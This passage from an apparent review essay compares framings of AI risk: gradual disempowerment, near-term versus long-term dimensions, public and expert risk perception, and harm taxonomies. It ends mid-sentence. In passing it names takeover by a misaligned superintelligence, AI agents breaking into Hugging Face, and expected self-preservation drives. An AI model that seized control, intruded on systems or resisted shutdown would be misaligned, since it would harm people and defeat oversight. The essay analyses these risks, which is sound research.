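Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe another slow route to catastrophe, in which nothing has to break down. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately influence them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to educate them and keep them productive. Governments that rely on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

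If AI does most of the work, this second protection weakens. Companies that keep human staff lose business to competitors that don't. As wages fall, people have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what people want. The government increasingly taxes AI profits instead of wages. It could use the money to support everyone, but people would then depend on a state that no longer needed their taxes.

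Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have little influence over the economy, culture or government. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI companies outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction.

| | Decisive | Accumulative | Gradual disempowerment |
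|---|---|---|---|
| **Source** | One superintelligent system | Many AI systems that cause separate disruptions | Institutions that replace people with AI |
| **Process** | The system rapidly takes control | Society becomes less able to recover | Institutions stop needing people |
| **Triggering event** | The creation of the system | A shock that society could once have survived | None needed |

Gradual disempowerment could therefore happen during an economic boom, even if every AI system did exactly what its operator asked. Stress tests might miss it, since a fully automated economy could recover very well from shocks. Kulveit and colleagues propose other measurements, such as AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how complex laws have become. Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research Claude leads is a similar measurement, although it covers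 who leads the work rather than who decides its purpose.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats the two slow routes as one. It defines "gradual loss of control" as a weakening of resilience that ends in a critical event, but its example is workers who lose their jobs to AI and can no longer afford to live. A sturdier power grid would help with weakening resilience but would not help these workers.

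The second problem also affects what counts as existential. Vredenburgh argues that a future in which people survive with very low wellbeing could be as bad as extinction. In their reply to her, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne doubt that such a future is likely. They argue that if AIs controlled humanity, lasting misery would seem to require that the AIs intended it, and that competition for resources that pushed people down to subsistence would probably push them below it. The second point is plausible, but in making the first they overlook the mechanism that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which rising prices for land and energy could make people poor without anyone intending it.

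### Whether ordinary harms become extreme

*AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) uses Kasirzadeh's hypothesis to argue that AI safety researchers should study harms to workers. It describes declining shared prosperity and impaired learning as problems that "may seem short-term" but are likely to set off a chain of effects leading to catastrophe.

Even if this is right, the collapse is extreme, but each of the yearly harms that contribute to it is not. In the calculation above, each year's harms remove 2 units of capacity, so preventing one year's harms would only delay the danger by a year. Similarly, a locked fire exit harms nobody on most days but may account for most of the deaths in a fire. Writing about existential risk, Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024) suggest that a complex system's vulnerabilities and exposure to hazards may contribute more than anything else to its collapse.

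Kasirzadeh accepts that some social harms have no existential implications, so anyone who claims that a particular harm has them should identify what it weakens and by how much. For example, job losses might weaken a government's finances, while a chatbot's bad poetry probably weakens nothing that matters in a crisis.

An ordinary harm can also become extreme in total if it affects enough people, even without a collapse. If a chatbot made a billion people slightly worse at judging evidence, the total effect could be very large. Li and colleagues think modest effects of this kind deserve sustained attention, but do not claim that such effects are as severe as existential risks.

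### The missing threshold

Neither Kasirzadeh nor Kulveit and colleagues say where the point of no return lies. Kasirzadeh leaves the threshold's value to later work and suggests estimating it from past trends, expert opinion and continuous monitoring. Kulveit and colleagues list the thresholds among their open questions.

As a result, nobody can yet test either scenario as a whole. If society has not collapsed by 2040, a supporter of the accumulative hypothesis can say that society has not yet reached the threshold. A few good years would not refute the hypothesis either, because Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries within a general decline. Researchers can still test individual steps, for example by checking whether recovery times are getting longer, if they decide beforehand what result would count against the hypothesis.

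Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that her model is too complex and unpredictable to be useful by arguing that its complexity is an advantage, because it reflects how societies work and shows what to monitor. This is a good reason to collect data, but a model can be realistic without being testable. The decisive route is also hard to test, because nobody can observe a superintelligent takeover in advance.

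Vredenburgh points out a practical difficulty for the precautionary principle, under which people should avoid policies with a suitable likelihood of very serious harm. Suppose a regulator bans any AI product that adds more than a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe. A thousand companies each apply to release a product that adds an independent one-in-10,000 chance. The regulator approves every application, although together the products create a risk of about 9.5 per cent (1 − 0.9999^1,000). A regulator who judged all the products together would probably refuse them, and the principle does not specify whether to judge them individually or together.

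Cappelen and colleagues accept that this is a political problem, but argue that an ideal use of the principle would still lead to a ban at some point, because the total risk must eventually pass the acceptable level, even if nobody can tell exactly when. They add that each year of AI development makes further development more likely, so a decision-maker should count some of that later risk now. This second point is more useful to a real regulator, who could set a limit for the total risk and review it each year without finding the exact point of no return.

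### Recovery and resistance

Kasirzadeh also discusses the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity or its prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, so a local failure can quickly become global, as COVID-19 did. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption can spread worldwide, but it did not cause a permanent collapse. Her scenario explains in much more detail how society would break down than why the survivors could never rebuild, and if they could rebuild, the catastrophe would be global but not existential.

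In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that both slow scenarios include only feedback that makes the danger worse. People also notice what is happening and resist. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Writers Guild of America has used strikes and bargaining to win rules on AI. Countries differ in their laws and labour protections, so Jedlička doubts that the same decline would happen everywhere. In the earlier calculation, repairs worth 2 units a year would be enough to stop the society's capacity from falling.

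Kulveit and colleagues think resistance may fail. Companies can use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and governments with AI-run police could suppress protests before they grew. A country that limited AI to protect its citizens might also fall behind those that did not. According to *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, some alignment researchers respond that this isn't a top problem now and that people can leave it to future AI. Leaving it to future AI would work only if those who controlled the AI still had reason to use it for everyone's benefit, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that reason to weaken.

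Jedlička imagines a conflict between people whose income depends on AI and people who have lost their work or independence because of it, so he does not assume that resistance would make the transition safe. He thinks the mere expectation of very advanced AI could cause such upheaval, so the most serious disruption might come before the technology.

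## Whether the four dimensions vary independently

Timing and extremity overlap, and other dimensions may be connected too. Prunkl and Whittlestone concede that their four dimensions are "not entirely independent", since researchers who look for the largest harms may have to accept more speculative questions. How much this matters for the labels "near-term" and "long-term" depends on the answers to three questions:

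- Is every combination of positions possible?
- Does a position on one dimension cause a position on another?
- Do some positions go together in practice?

A risk can involve low capability and still be extreme. For example, simple software could do enormous harm by giving a false warning of a nuclear attack. Greater capability may still cause greater harm, since a more capable machine can do more damage when it fails. Capability and extremity may also appear together on lists of concerns simply because few researchers study the minor inconveniences a superintelligence might cause.

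### The sixteen combinations

If each dimension has only two levels, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. Sorting concerns into them requires a cut-off for each dimension, and any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. These will do for illustration:

- **Capability** is "current" if the AI of 2026 is enough to cause the harm, and otherwise "advanced".
- **Timing** is "brief" if the harm begins and ends within ten years of the AI's release, and otherwise "lasting" (which here includes harms that begin late).
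- **Certainty** is "established" if the harm is both likely and well understood, and otherwise "uncertain".
- **Extremity** is "extreme" if the harm could kill a million people or do comparable damage, and otherwise "limited".

In ordinary use, "near-term" suggests a harm that is current, brief, established and limited, and "long-term" suggests the opposite on all four. The other 14 combinations have no name. The labels are less precise than this implies. When Prunkl and Whittlestone describe the two clusters, they say that near-term issues vary in scale, and they don't mention how certain long-term issues are.

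The classification would have six dimensions and 64 combinations if it separated when a harm begins from how long it lasts, and how likely the harm is from how well people understand it.

### Six cases

The following table applies the cut-offs to six concerns. An asterisk marks an entry on which informed people disagree.

| Case | Capability | Timing | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
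| **Biased welfare scoring with lasting effects** | Current: simple statistics are enough | Lasting: debt and missed schooling can hold a family back for decades | Established*: officials can count wrong refusals, but the later effects are hard to trace | Limited: it can ruin families but is very unlikely to kill a million people |
| **Emissions from data centres** | Current: existing data centres use electricity from fossil fuels | Lasting: carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries | Established: engineers can measure the electricity, and the physics of warming is well understood | Limited*: AI adds a small share to a very large problem |
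| **AI-aided biological weapons** | Current*: developers could not rule out that their 2025 models would help novices | Brief: an outbreak could start soon and end within a few years | Uncertain: tests can measure a model's help but not how many people will attempt an attack | Extreme: a pandemic could kill millions |
| **Autonomous intrusion by current agents** | Current: agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 | Brief: the attack lasted days | Established: investigators have studied a real case | Limited: it affected computer systems |
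| **Gradual loss of human influence** | Advanced: AI would have to do most of the work people do now | Lasting: people might never regain their influence | Uncertain*: nobody knows where the point of no return is, or how well people would resist | Extreme*: it could impoverish humanity, unless governments share the wealth |
| **Takeover by a misaligned superintelligence** | Advanced: it would have to defeat everyone trying to stop it | Lasting: people could not take back control | Uncertain*: estimates of its probability differ enormously | Extreme: it could kill everyone |

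The labels "near-term" and "long-term" fit only three of these cases on every dimension. Gradual loss of influence and takeover both match "long-term". Intrusion by current agents matches "near-term", although unauthorised action by machines is a typical concern of AI safety. Welfare scoring and emissions have lasting effects but otherwise look near-term. AI-aided biological weapons involve current AI and a brief event, but the harm is uncertain and extreme. The table deliberately includes awkward cases, so it is not an estimate of how often the labels fail.

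Experts disagree most widely about takeover. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists experts' estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. They range from zero (Yann LeCun, an AI researcher) to almost 100 per cent (Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety).

The entry for emissions is disputed because some experts think environmental harm from AI could be catastrophic. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to assess 24 AI risks. Using the Delphi method, the experts answered anonymously over several rounds and could revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. They estimated how likely each risk within their expertise was to cause different levels of harm by late 2030. The experts gave environmental harm a 12 per cent chance of becoming catastrophic even if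 governments and companies took cost-effective precautions, the same chance as for weapons and cyberattacks.

"Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage on a similar scale to something less tangible, such as democracy. But $100 billion is less than a thousandth of the world's annual output, so a harm could pass the financial threshold while causing far fewer than a million deaths. That threshold is a reason to take large environmental harm seriously, but it does not show that emissions from data centres belong in the same category as a pandemic.

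### Combinations that stay empty

Most of the remaining combinations are easy to fill with other examples:

| | Established, limited | Established, extreme | Uncertain, limited | Uncertain, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Current, brief** | Agents break into a company's computers | Empty | A chatbot makes some users lonelier for a few months | AI helps someone start a pandemic |
| **Current, lasting** | Biased welfare scores; emissions, if limited | Emissions, if extreme | People get used to less privacy at work | Many AI systems together weaken society until it collapses |
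| **Advanced, brief** | Empty | Empty | A wave of job losses ends once people find other work | An AI attack cuts off the world's electricity for a month |
| **Advanced, lasting** | Empty | Empty | Surgeons forget an operation that only robots now perform | Gradual loss of influence; takeover |

Four of the five empty cells combine advanced AI with an established harm. Nobody can test advanced AI before it exists, so its effects are hard to understand well. When people can confidently predict a harm from better AI, such as more convincing fraud, it is usually because current AI already causes that harm, which then belongs in one of the "current" rows.

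These cells could fill as forecasting improves. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's near-certainty might also move takeover into the "established, extreme" column, though a high probability does not by itself mean that the mechanism is well understood.

The fifth empty cell is for a brief, extreme and established harm from current AI. To fill it, existing systems would have to be on course to do enormous damage in a way that people already understood, which would give governments a strong reason to intervene. Whether the cell stays empty depends on the definition of "extreme". At a threshold of $100 billion, a large enough wave of AI fraud could fill it without killing anyone.

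If "extreme" were defined more strictly, as "existential", four of the sixteen combinations would be impossible. An existential catastrophe is permanent by definition, so no extreme harm could be brief.

### Why some positions go together

Some of the connections between the dimensions are causal. No one can observe what a system does until engineers build it, so predictions about systems more capable than today's tend to be less certain. Predictions about the distant future also tend to be less certain, because laws, habits and other technologies will change in the meantime.

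A harm's position on these dimensions also changes when people respond to it. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, experts assessed every risk with and without new precautions. One risk was "dangerous capabilities", meaning abilities such as deception or weapons design that could cause mass harm through misuse or accident. The experts estimated that precautions would lower its chance of causing a catastrophe from 21.5 to about 12 per cent. For competition between AI developers, they estimated a fall from 16.6 to about 7 per cent. The extremity of a danger can therefore indirectly make it less likely, if a frightening forecast persuades a government to act.

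The pattern may also result from how researchers choose their subjects. Suppose there are 100 possible AI harms, 25 in each combination of certainty and extremity, so that the two dimensions are unrelated. Researchers ignore the 25 that are both uncertain and limited, because they seem neither important nor easy to study. Of the 75 that remain, all 25 uncertain harms are extreme, but only 25 of the 50 established ones are. Someone who read only the published research would wrongly conclude that uncertain harms tend to be more extreme.

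This kind of selection could explain part of the tension that Prunkl and Whittlestone see between studying well-understood problems and studying extreme ones, though it is unknown how much of the real pattern comes from it.

Extremity and probability are also connected. Within a single kind of harm, raising the threshold for extremity can only lower the probability or leave it unchanged. For example, any fraud that costs a billion dollars also costs at least a million, so a loss of at least a billion cannot be more likely than a loss of at least a million. This rule does not apply across different kinds of harm, so a devastating pandemic may be more likely than a particular minor fault in a music app.

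For the same reason, one position on a scale of extremity is a simplification. Two risks can have similar average severity but different chances of causing a catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, the experts gave false information an average severity of 3.44 and dangerous capabilities 3.49. But without new precautions, they gave false information a 12.8 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and dangerous capabilities a 21.5 per cent chance.

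The experts' answers also don't clearly separate mild near-term harms from extreme long-term ones. Even with precautions, the experts put the chance of catastrophe above 10 per cent for five risks: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm. They put it at 5 per cent or more for all 24 risks, including discrimination and loss of privacy.

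Saeri and colleagues describe these figures as summaries of belief, not measured frequencies. The figures also depend strongly on the threshold. Forecasters in tournaments that defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths put the probability of one by 2030 at only 0.01 to 0.35 per cent. Many familiar harms look potentially extreme at the lower threshold, but this is much less clear at the higher one.

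### How the public judges AI hazards

A harm's actual position on the four dimensions may differ from where people perceive it to be. Much of the evidence on perception comes from the psychometric paradigm, a survey method that the psychologist Paul Slovic described in *Science* in 1987. Participants rate hazards on features such as how new, deadly or controllable they are. Researchers then use factor analysis to find groups of ratings that tend to rise and fall together.

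Slovic's work identified two main factors. "Dread" covers severe consequences, lack of control and the potential for catastrophe. "Unknown" covers hazards that are new, hard to observe, slow to take effect and poorly understood. These factors divide the subject differently from Prunkl and Whittlestone's dimensions, because "dread" combines extremity with lack of control and "unknown" combines low certainty with delayed timing.

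Researchers often describe the two factors as largely independent. If so, people do not generally assume that a terrible hazard must also be a mysterious one, even though the label "long-term" suggests that the two go together. But the traditional method partly builds in this independence. *Credible Threat*, a comparison of attitudes to COVID-19 and climate change, describes a standard step, varimax rotation, that keeps the factors uncorrelated. In its analysis of climate change using this method, ratings of how well known the risk is clustered with dread and moral judgements instead of forming a separate factor.

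In *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025) applied Slovic's approach to seven digital hazards, including phishing, identity theft and generative AI. In April 2025, 300 Italian workers, about half of them in information technology, scored each hazard for overall riskiness and answered nine questions about dread and the unknown.

Generative AI was the only one of the seven hazards that participants rated as both highly dreaded and highly unknown. The survey's definition covered existing tools such as ChatGPT, so this result does not fit the usual picture of near-term AI as well understood. Participants nevertheless rated generative AI among the least risky of the seven, along with browsing the internet. For every hazard, people who felt more dread tended to see more risk, but how unknown the hazard seemed made little difference.

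Carbone and colleagues also sorted the participants into four groups. One found digital hazards frightening but familiar, another was relaxed about them, a third found them frightening and mysterious, and the last fell between the extremes. The groups were only weakly separated. A standard measure of separation, which runs from −1 to 1, averaged 0.10, so many participants were almost as close to another group as to their own.

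A larger German survey, *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), measured perceived likelihood more directly. Its 1,100 participants, chosen to resemble the population, each received 15 statements from a list of 71 about what AI might do. They rated how likely each development was within ten years and how risky it seemed to them personally.

Across the 71 statements, the correlation between perceived likelihood and perceived risk was 0.15, which was not statistically significant. (A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one.) People thought criminal misuse of AI was very likely and very risky, but that was not the general pattern. Perceived risk was more closely related to perceived benefit, as people tended to consider useful developments less risky.

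Across individuals, the correlation was slightly higher, at 0.21, so people who expected more of the developments to happen also tended to see more risk in AI. Both results can be true because the first compares developments and the second compares people. One possible reason for the second is a general attitude to technology. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) cites the cultural theory of risk, which holds that people who worry about one technology are likely to worry about others because of their broader worldview.

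In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), AI experts rated AI developments as more likely but less risky than the public did. Both surveys measured perceptions, and many of their statements were not about harms (one was that AI is humorous). The surveys are good evidence that people can separate likelihood from risk, but much weaker evidence about whether the more likely AI harms are smaller.

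### Clusters of expert opinion

Experts' views on different questions about advanced AI tend to be correlated. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of machine-learning papers, and received 111 responses. About two thirds of respondents were academics, and 9 per cent worked on AI safety. Respondents rated nine statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

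Field describes two views of AI. People who see it as a "controllable tool" tend to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that others exaggerate catastrophic risks. People who see it as an "uncontrollable agent" tend to expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The belief that AGI is too far away to worry about also correlated strongly with other beliefs, so opinions about timing are part of the same pattern.

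These views are more loosely connected than the word "camps" suggests. Field linked two statements if the correlation between their answers was at least 0.25 and statistically significant. At a correlation of 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in the other. Unlike Carbone and colleagues, Field did not assign each person to a group.

Some 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20 per cent must have agreed with both statements, because the two figures add up to 120 per cent.

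*The Economics of p(doom)* describes Field's groups as "polarized", but the spread of answers does not support this. For the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, the standard deviation was 1.19 on a five-point scale. It would have been 1.41 if all five answers were equally common, and 2 if half the respondents had chosen each extreme.

Familiarity with AI safety research may explain some of the pattern. Among people who knew about "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than people), 15 per cent thought that AI could always be switched off, compared with 41 per cent of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. But people who are already worried may be more likely to read it, and when Field gave participants a short article, their opinions hardly changed.

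The sample was small, and people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond. Most respondents (57 per cent) agreed that some present or future AIs may deserve moral concern. This belief had little connection with their other answers, so an expert's views on catastrophe are a poor guide to their views on the welfare of AI systems.

### How much a two-way label reveals

Timing and extremity partly overlap, since both include how long a harm lasts. The other pairs of dimensions are distinct but correlated. Almost every combination is possible, and most have a plausible example. However, concerns about advanced AI tend to be uncertain, and those that attract the most research also tend to be extreme.

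If the dimensions are correlated, knowing a concern's position on one helps in guessing the others, but the chance of at least one error grows with each guess. Suppose someone knows only that a concern involves advanced AI and can guess its timing, certainty and extremity with 80 per cent accuracy each. If the errors are independent, all three guesses will be right only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51 per cent of the time. Even at 95 per cent accuracy, at least one guess would be wrong for about one concern in seven.

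A label can also go out of date, as "long-term" did for break-ins by AI agents. How much these errors matter depends on the decision. Conference organisers can use "near-term" and "long-term" to divide talks between two rooms, because a misplaced talk does little harm. A health ministry deciding whether to prepare for AI-aided biological weapons needs to know how soon an attack could happen and how many people it could kill, and neither label conveys both correctly.

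## Taxonomies of AI harm: by cause, by kind of harm and by who is affected

A health ministry preparing for AI-aided biological weapons also needs to know who might cause an attack and who would suffer most from it. A taxonomy sorts harms or risks into named categories and can provide some of this information, unlike the labels "near-term" and "long-term" or the four dimensions behind them. Researchers and governments have published dozens of taxonomies, most of which sort by cause, by kind of harm or by who is affected.

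Taxonomies differ in how they use terms. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "privacy", which one taxonomy may use for a model that leaks personal details from its training data and another for freedom from government surveillance.

### Accident, misuse and structure

In 2019 most analysts divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse means that people use AI unethically, for instance to make a fake video that disrupts an election. Accidents happen when an AI system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and crashes. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories focus attention on the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the system or the system that failed. They added a third cause, structure, meaning the environment and incentives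 that shape people's decisions.

One historical example is the European railway network before the First World War. Some historians think its interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a large war. Nobody misused the trains, and they worked as designed. AI could have a similar effect if it became good enough at tracking submarines and missiles. A country that feared losing its nuclear weapons in a surprise attack might escalate early in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

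One way to recognise a structural risk is to imagine changing one person's behaviour. If a fraudster gives up or an engineer takes more care, a particular misuse or accident becomes less likely, but a structural risk stays about the same because other people face the same pressures.

Structural causes can also contribute to events that look like accidents. After one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone in 2018, commentators blamed its vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

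The Uber crash does not fit well into any of the three categories. The engineers disabled the brake on purpose but did not want anyone to die, so the crash seems like more than an accident but less than misuse. Commercial pressure affects so many decisions about AI that almost every harm has some structural cause. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe structure as a perspective that complements the other two, and it is more useful as an additional factor to investigate than as a third category.

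These causes apply to AI of any capability. A self-driving car misreading a road and a superintelligence pursuing the wrong goal would both be accidents in this sense, although people would call the first a near-term concern and the second a long-term one.

### Critch and Russell's decision tree

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, wanted a taxonomy without gaps. They based it on accountability: whose actions lead to the harm, whether those people form a unified group and whether they act deliberately. Their method resembles fault tree analysis, which safety engineers use to check that they have considered every way a machine could fail. The taxonomy covers only harms on the scale of a whole society. To classify one, a person works through five questions and stops at the first "no":

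| Question | Category if the answer is "no" |
|---|---|
| Is one unified group mainly accountable for creating the AI? | Type 1: diffusion of responsibility |
| Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | Type 2: bigger than expected |
| Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | Type 3: worse than expected |
| Did they intend it to harm anyone? | Type 4: wilful indifference |
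| Were they mainly acting for a state? | Type 5: criminal weaponisation |

If all five answers are "yes", the harm belongs to Type 6, state weaponisation.

The flash crash of 2010 is a real example of Type 1. Trading programs from many companies reacted to one another and wiped more than $1 trillion off the value of American shares within minutes, though people reversed the damage.

Critch and Russell also illustrate Type 1 with two fictional stories. In one, employers use a free algorithm to predict which job applicants are likely to be arrested. People who resemble past offenders cannot find work, and some of them steal to get by. The police use the same algorithm to choose whom to investigate, so they arrest more unemployed people, which the algorithm counts as evidence that its predictions were right. In the other story, which resembles gradual disempowerment, competing companies automate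 nearly all their jobs, and firms in mining, construction and freight begin to trade mainly with one another. By the time anyone tries to stop them, they are using up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humanity needs to survive.

An AI ethics researcher would recognise the first story and an AI safety researcher the second. Both stories belong to the same type because no single creator is responsible, and both problems need rules that bind many organisations at once. Classifying harms by cause can therefore reveal a shared remedy that is harder to see when the problems are labelled "ethics" and "safety".

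A taxonomy can cover every harm without being useful. Critch and Russell give the example of sorting harms by whether they occur on a prime-numbered day of the month. They think a taxonomy should reveal new risks or suggest ways to intervene. Type 1 does well by this standard, since earlier research on existential risk had mostly considered a single misaligned system. The other types are harder to apply because they depend on what the creators expected and intended. If an app makes millions of teenagers anxious, an outsider may need the company's internal emails to tell whether the harm is Type 3 or Type 4.

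### Kinds of harm from language models

In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), Weidinger and colleagues sorted risks mainly by the kind of harm, so that developers could anticipate problems before they occurred. Their taxonomy has six areas, which a 2022 version names as follows (the examples are illustrations):

- **Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion:** a chatbot assumes that every doctor is a man.
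- **Information hazards:** a model reveals someone's home address.
- **Misinformation harms:** a chatbot gives a patient the wrong dose.
- **Malicious uses:** a criminal uses a model to write scam emails.
- **Human-computer interaction harms:** a lonely user comes to depend on a chatbot.
- **Environmental and socioeconomic harms:** translators lose work.

Unlike the other categories, "malicious uses" is defined by cause. A made-up scandal about a politician is a misinformation harm if a chatbot produces it by mistake, but a malicious use if a propagandist asks for it, even though readers end up with the same false belief. Developers have a reason to separate the two cases, since making a model more accurate won't stop people from deliberately using it to produce falsehoods. But counting only "misinformation harms" leaves out the harm from deliberate falsehoods.

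### Harms to people, groups and societies

Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, paid more attention to who suffers. They reviewed 172 articles and frameworks, mostly from computing research, and grouped the harms into five types with 20 subtypes:

| Type | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | A system portrays social groups in ways that reinforce unjust hierarchies | An image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" returns mostly Black women |
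| Allocative | A system withholds opportunities or resources from marginalised groups | Hiring software ranks men's CVs above women's |
| Quality-of-service | A system works worse for some groups | Speech recognition misunderstands some accents |
| Interpersonal | A system damages relationships, health, privacy or people's control over their lives | A man tracks his former partner through her car's app |
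| Societal | Systems harm politics, culture, the economy or the environment | Automated accounts spread propaganda before an election |

Shelby and colleagues cite research in which speech recognition got 35 per cent of words wrong for Black speakers and 19 per cent for white speakers. If 90 per cent of a product's users were white and 10 per cent were Black, the overall error rate would be (0.9 × 19) + (0.1 × 35) = 20.6 per cent. That figure alone would give little idea of how badly the product served its Black users. Many people respond to such errors by changing how they speak, and Shelby and colleagues count that extra effort as a harm.

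The focus on marginalised groups also excludes some harms from the taxonomy. If a fault in a bank's software made it refuse loans at random, the rejected applicants could lose as much money as victims of discrimination, but their loss would not count as an allocative harm. One argument for the narrower definition is that people who already face discrimination may find it harder to borrow elsewhere. However, a regulator who wanted to count every wrongful refusal would need a broader one.

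Shelby and colleagues accept that their categories overlap. Alienation, for example, appears under both representational and quality-of-service harms. They also warn that the research they reviewed mainly reflects Western views, and that any taxonomy can discourage people from imagining harms it doesn't list. Their taxonomy has no category for AI systems that resist human control.

### How researchers built the MIT AI Risk Repository

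The largest attempt to combine such schemes is the AI Risk Repository, a public database maintained by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland. In April 2024, Slattery and colleagues searched academic databases and preprint servers for documents that proposed general classifications of AI risk. References from those documents and suggestions from experts brought the total to 17,288 records.

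Two reviewers screened titles and abstracts using software that ranked the remaining records by likely relevance, based on their earlier decisions. They stopped after 7,945 records, when relevant ones had become rare. They assessed 91 documents in full and kept 43. Later recommendations brought the total to 74.

The researchers copied each document's risks into the database, keeping the original wording as far as possible. The database had about 770 entries when it opened in August 2024, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). The March 2026 version of the paper reports 1,725. There are fewer distinct risks than entries because many documents list the same ones. Entries also vary in breadth, from "privacy risks" in general to one way of leaking data.

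To organise the entries, the researchers chose an existing taxonomy, sorted entries into it, changed the categories when entries did not fit, and repeated the process until the categories were stable. They did this twice, because some documents classified causes and others classified harms. For causes they started with a 2016 scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The resulting causal taxonomy has three parts:

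| Part | Categories and their shares of the entries |
|---|---|
| Entity: whose decision or action causes the risk | AI 42%, human 38%, both or unclear 21% |
| Intent: whether the outcome is an expected result of pursuing a goal | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, unclear about 30% |
| Timing: when the risk occurs | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62%, both or unclear 25% |

The shares cover the 1,480 entries that had enough detail, and rounding can take a row slightly over 100 per cent.

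"Timing" here means whether a risk arises before or after a system's deployment, not how soon it will arise. A biased welfare system in use today and a superintelligence released in 2045 both belong under "after deployment", while a dangerous experiment belongs under "before deployment" whether it takes place next week or in 20 years. The 62 per cent figure therefore doesn't measure the share of either present or long-term risks.

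### What the Repository contains

For kinds of harm, the researchers started with Weidinger and colleagues' 2022 taxonomy. The entries that most often failed to fit concerned unsafe or unreliable AI systems, attacks on those systems, and competition or weak governance. Slattery and colleagues made room for them and ended up with seven domains and 24 subdomains:

| Domain | Some of its subdomains |
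|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; attacks on AI systems |
| Misinformation | False information; loss of a shared view of reality |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Cyberattacks and weapons; fraud and scams |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance; loss of human autonomy |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentration of power; inequality; environmental harm |
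| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI that pursues its own goals; dangerous capabilities |

The first domain contains many of the typical concerns of AI ethics, and the last contains many of those of AI safety. Having both in one list makes it easy to compare how much attention each receives, but attention is not a measure of danger. If 20 documents each mention a risk once, it gets 20 entries, even if it is rare and mild.

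Reported incidents break down differently from the Repository's entries. The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm from AI, and its website offers three taxonomies for searching them, including the Repository's. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses language models to classify the same reports. An earlier version of the tracker classified 51 per cent of incidents as intentional, compared with 35 per cent of the Repository's entries, and 2 per cent as occurring before deployment, compared with 13 per cent of entries. The largest domain was malicious actors, with 426 incidents, of which 329 involved fraud, scams or targeted manipulation.

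These shares don't measure danger either. Reporting is voluntary, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* warns that this biases the sample. A victim may report a deepfake scam the same day, while an applicant rejected by biased software may never learn of the bias. A failure inside a laboratory may also never become public. Databases of past incidents also can't include catastrophes that haven't happened yet.

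### Official schemes

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) sorts eight risks into three categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The first two closely match misuse and accident. Systemic risks result from the widespread use of AI across society and the economy. The report describes the categories as neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive.

Bengio and colleagues' list is short partly because they limited the 2026 edition to risks that arise from the most capable general-purpose AI. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm. They wanted the narrower report to complement broader assessments, including one by a United Nations scientific panel, so they left out bias to divide the work, not because they thought it mattered less. The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to *Frontier AI Safety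 and Governance 2026* (2026).

The European Union's AI Act, a law adopted in 2024, sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. Lawyers usually describe four tiers:

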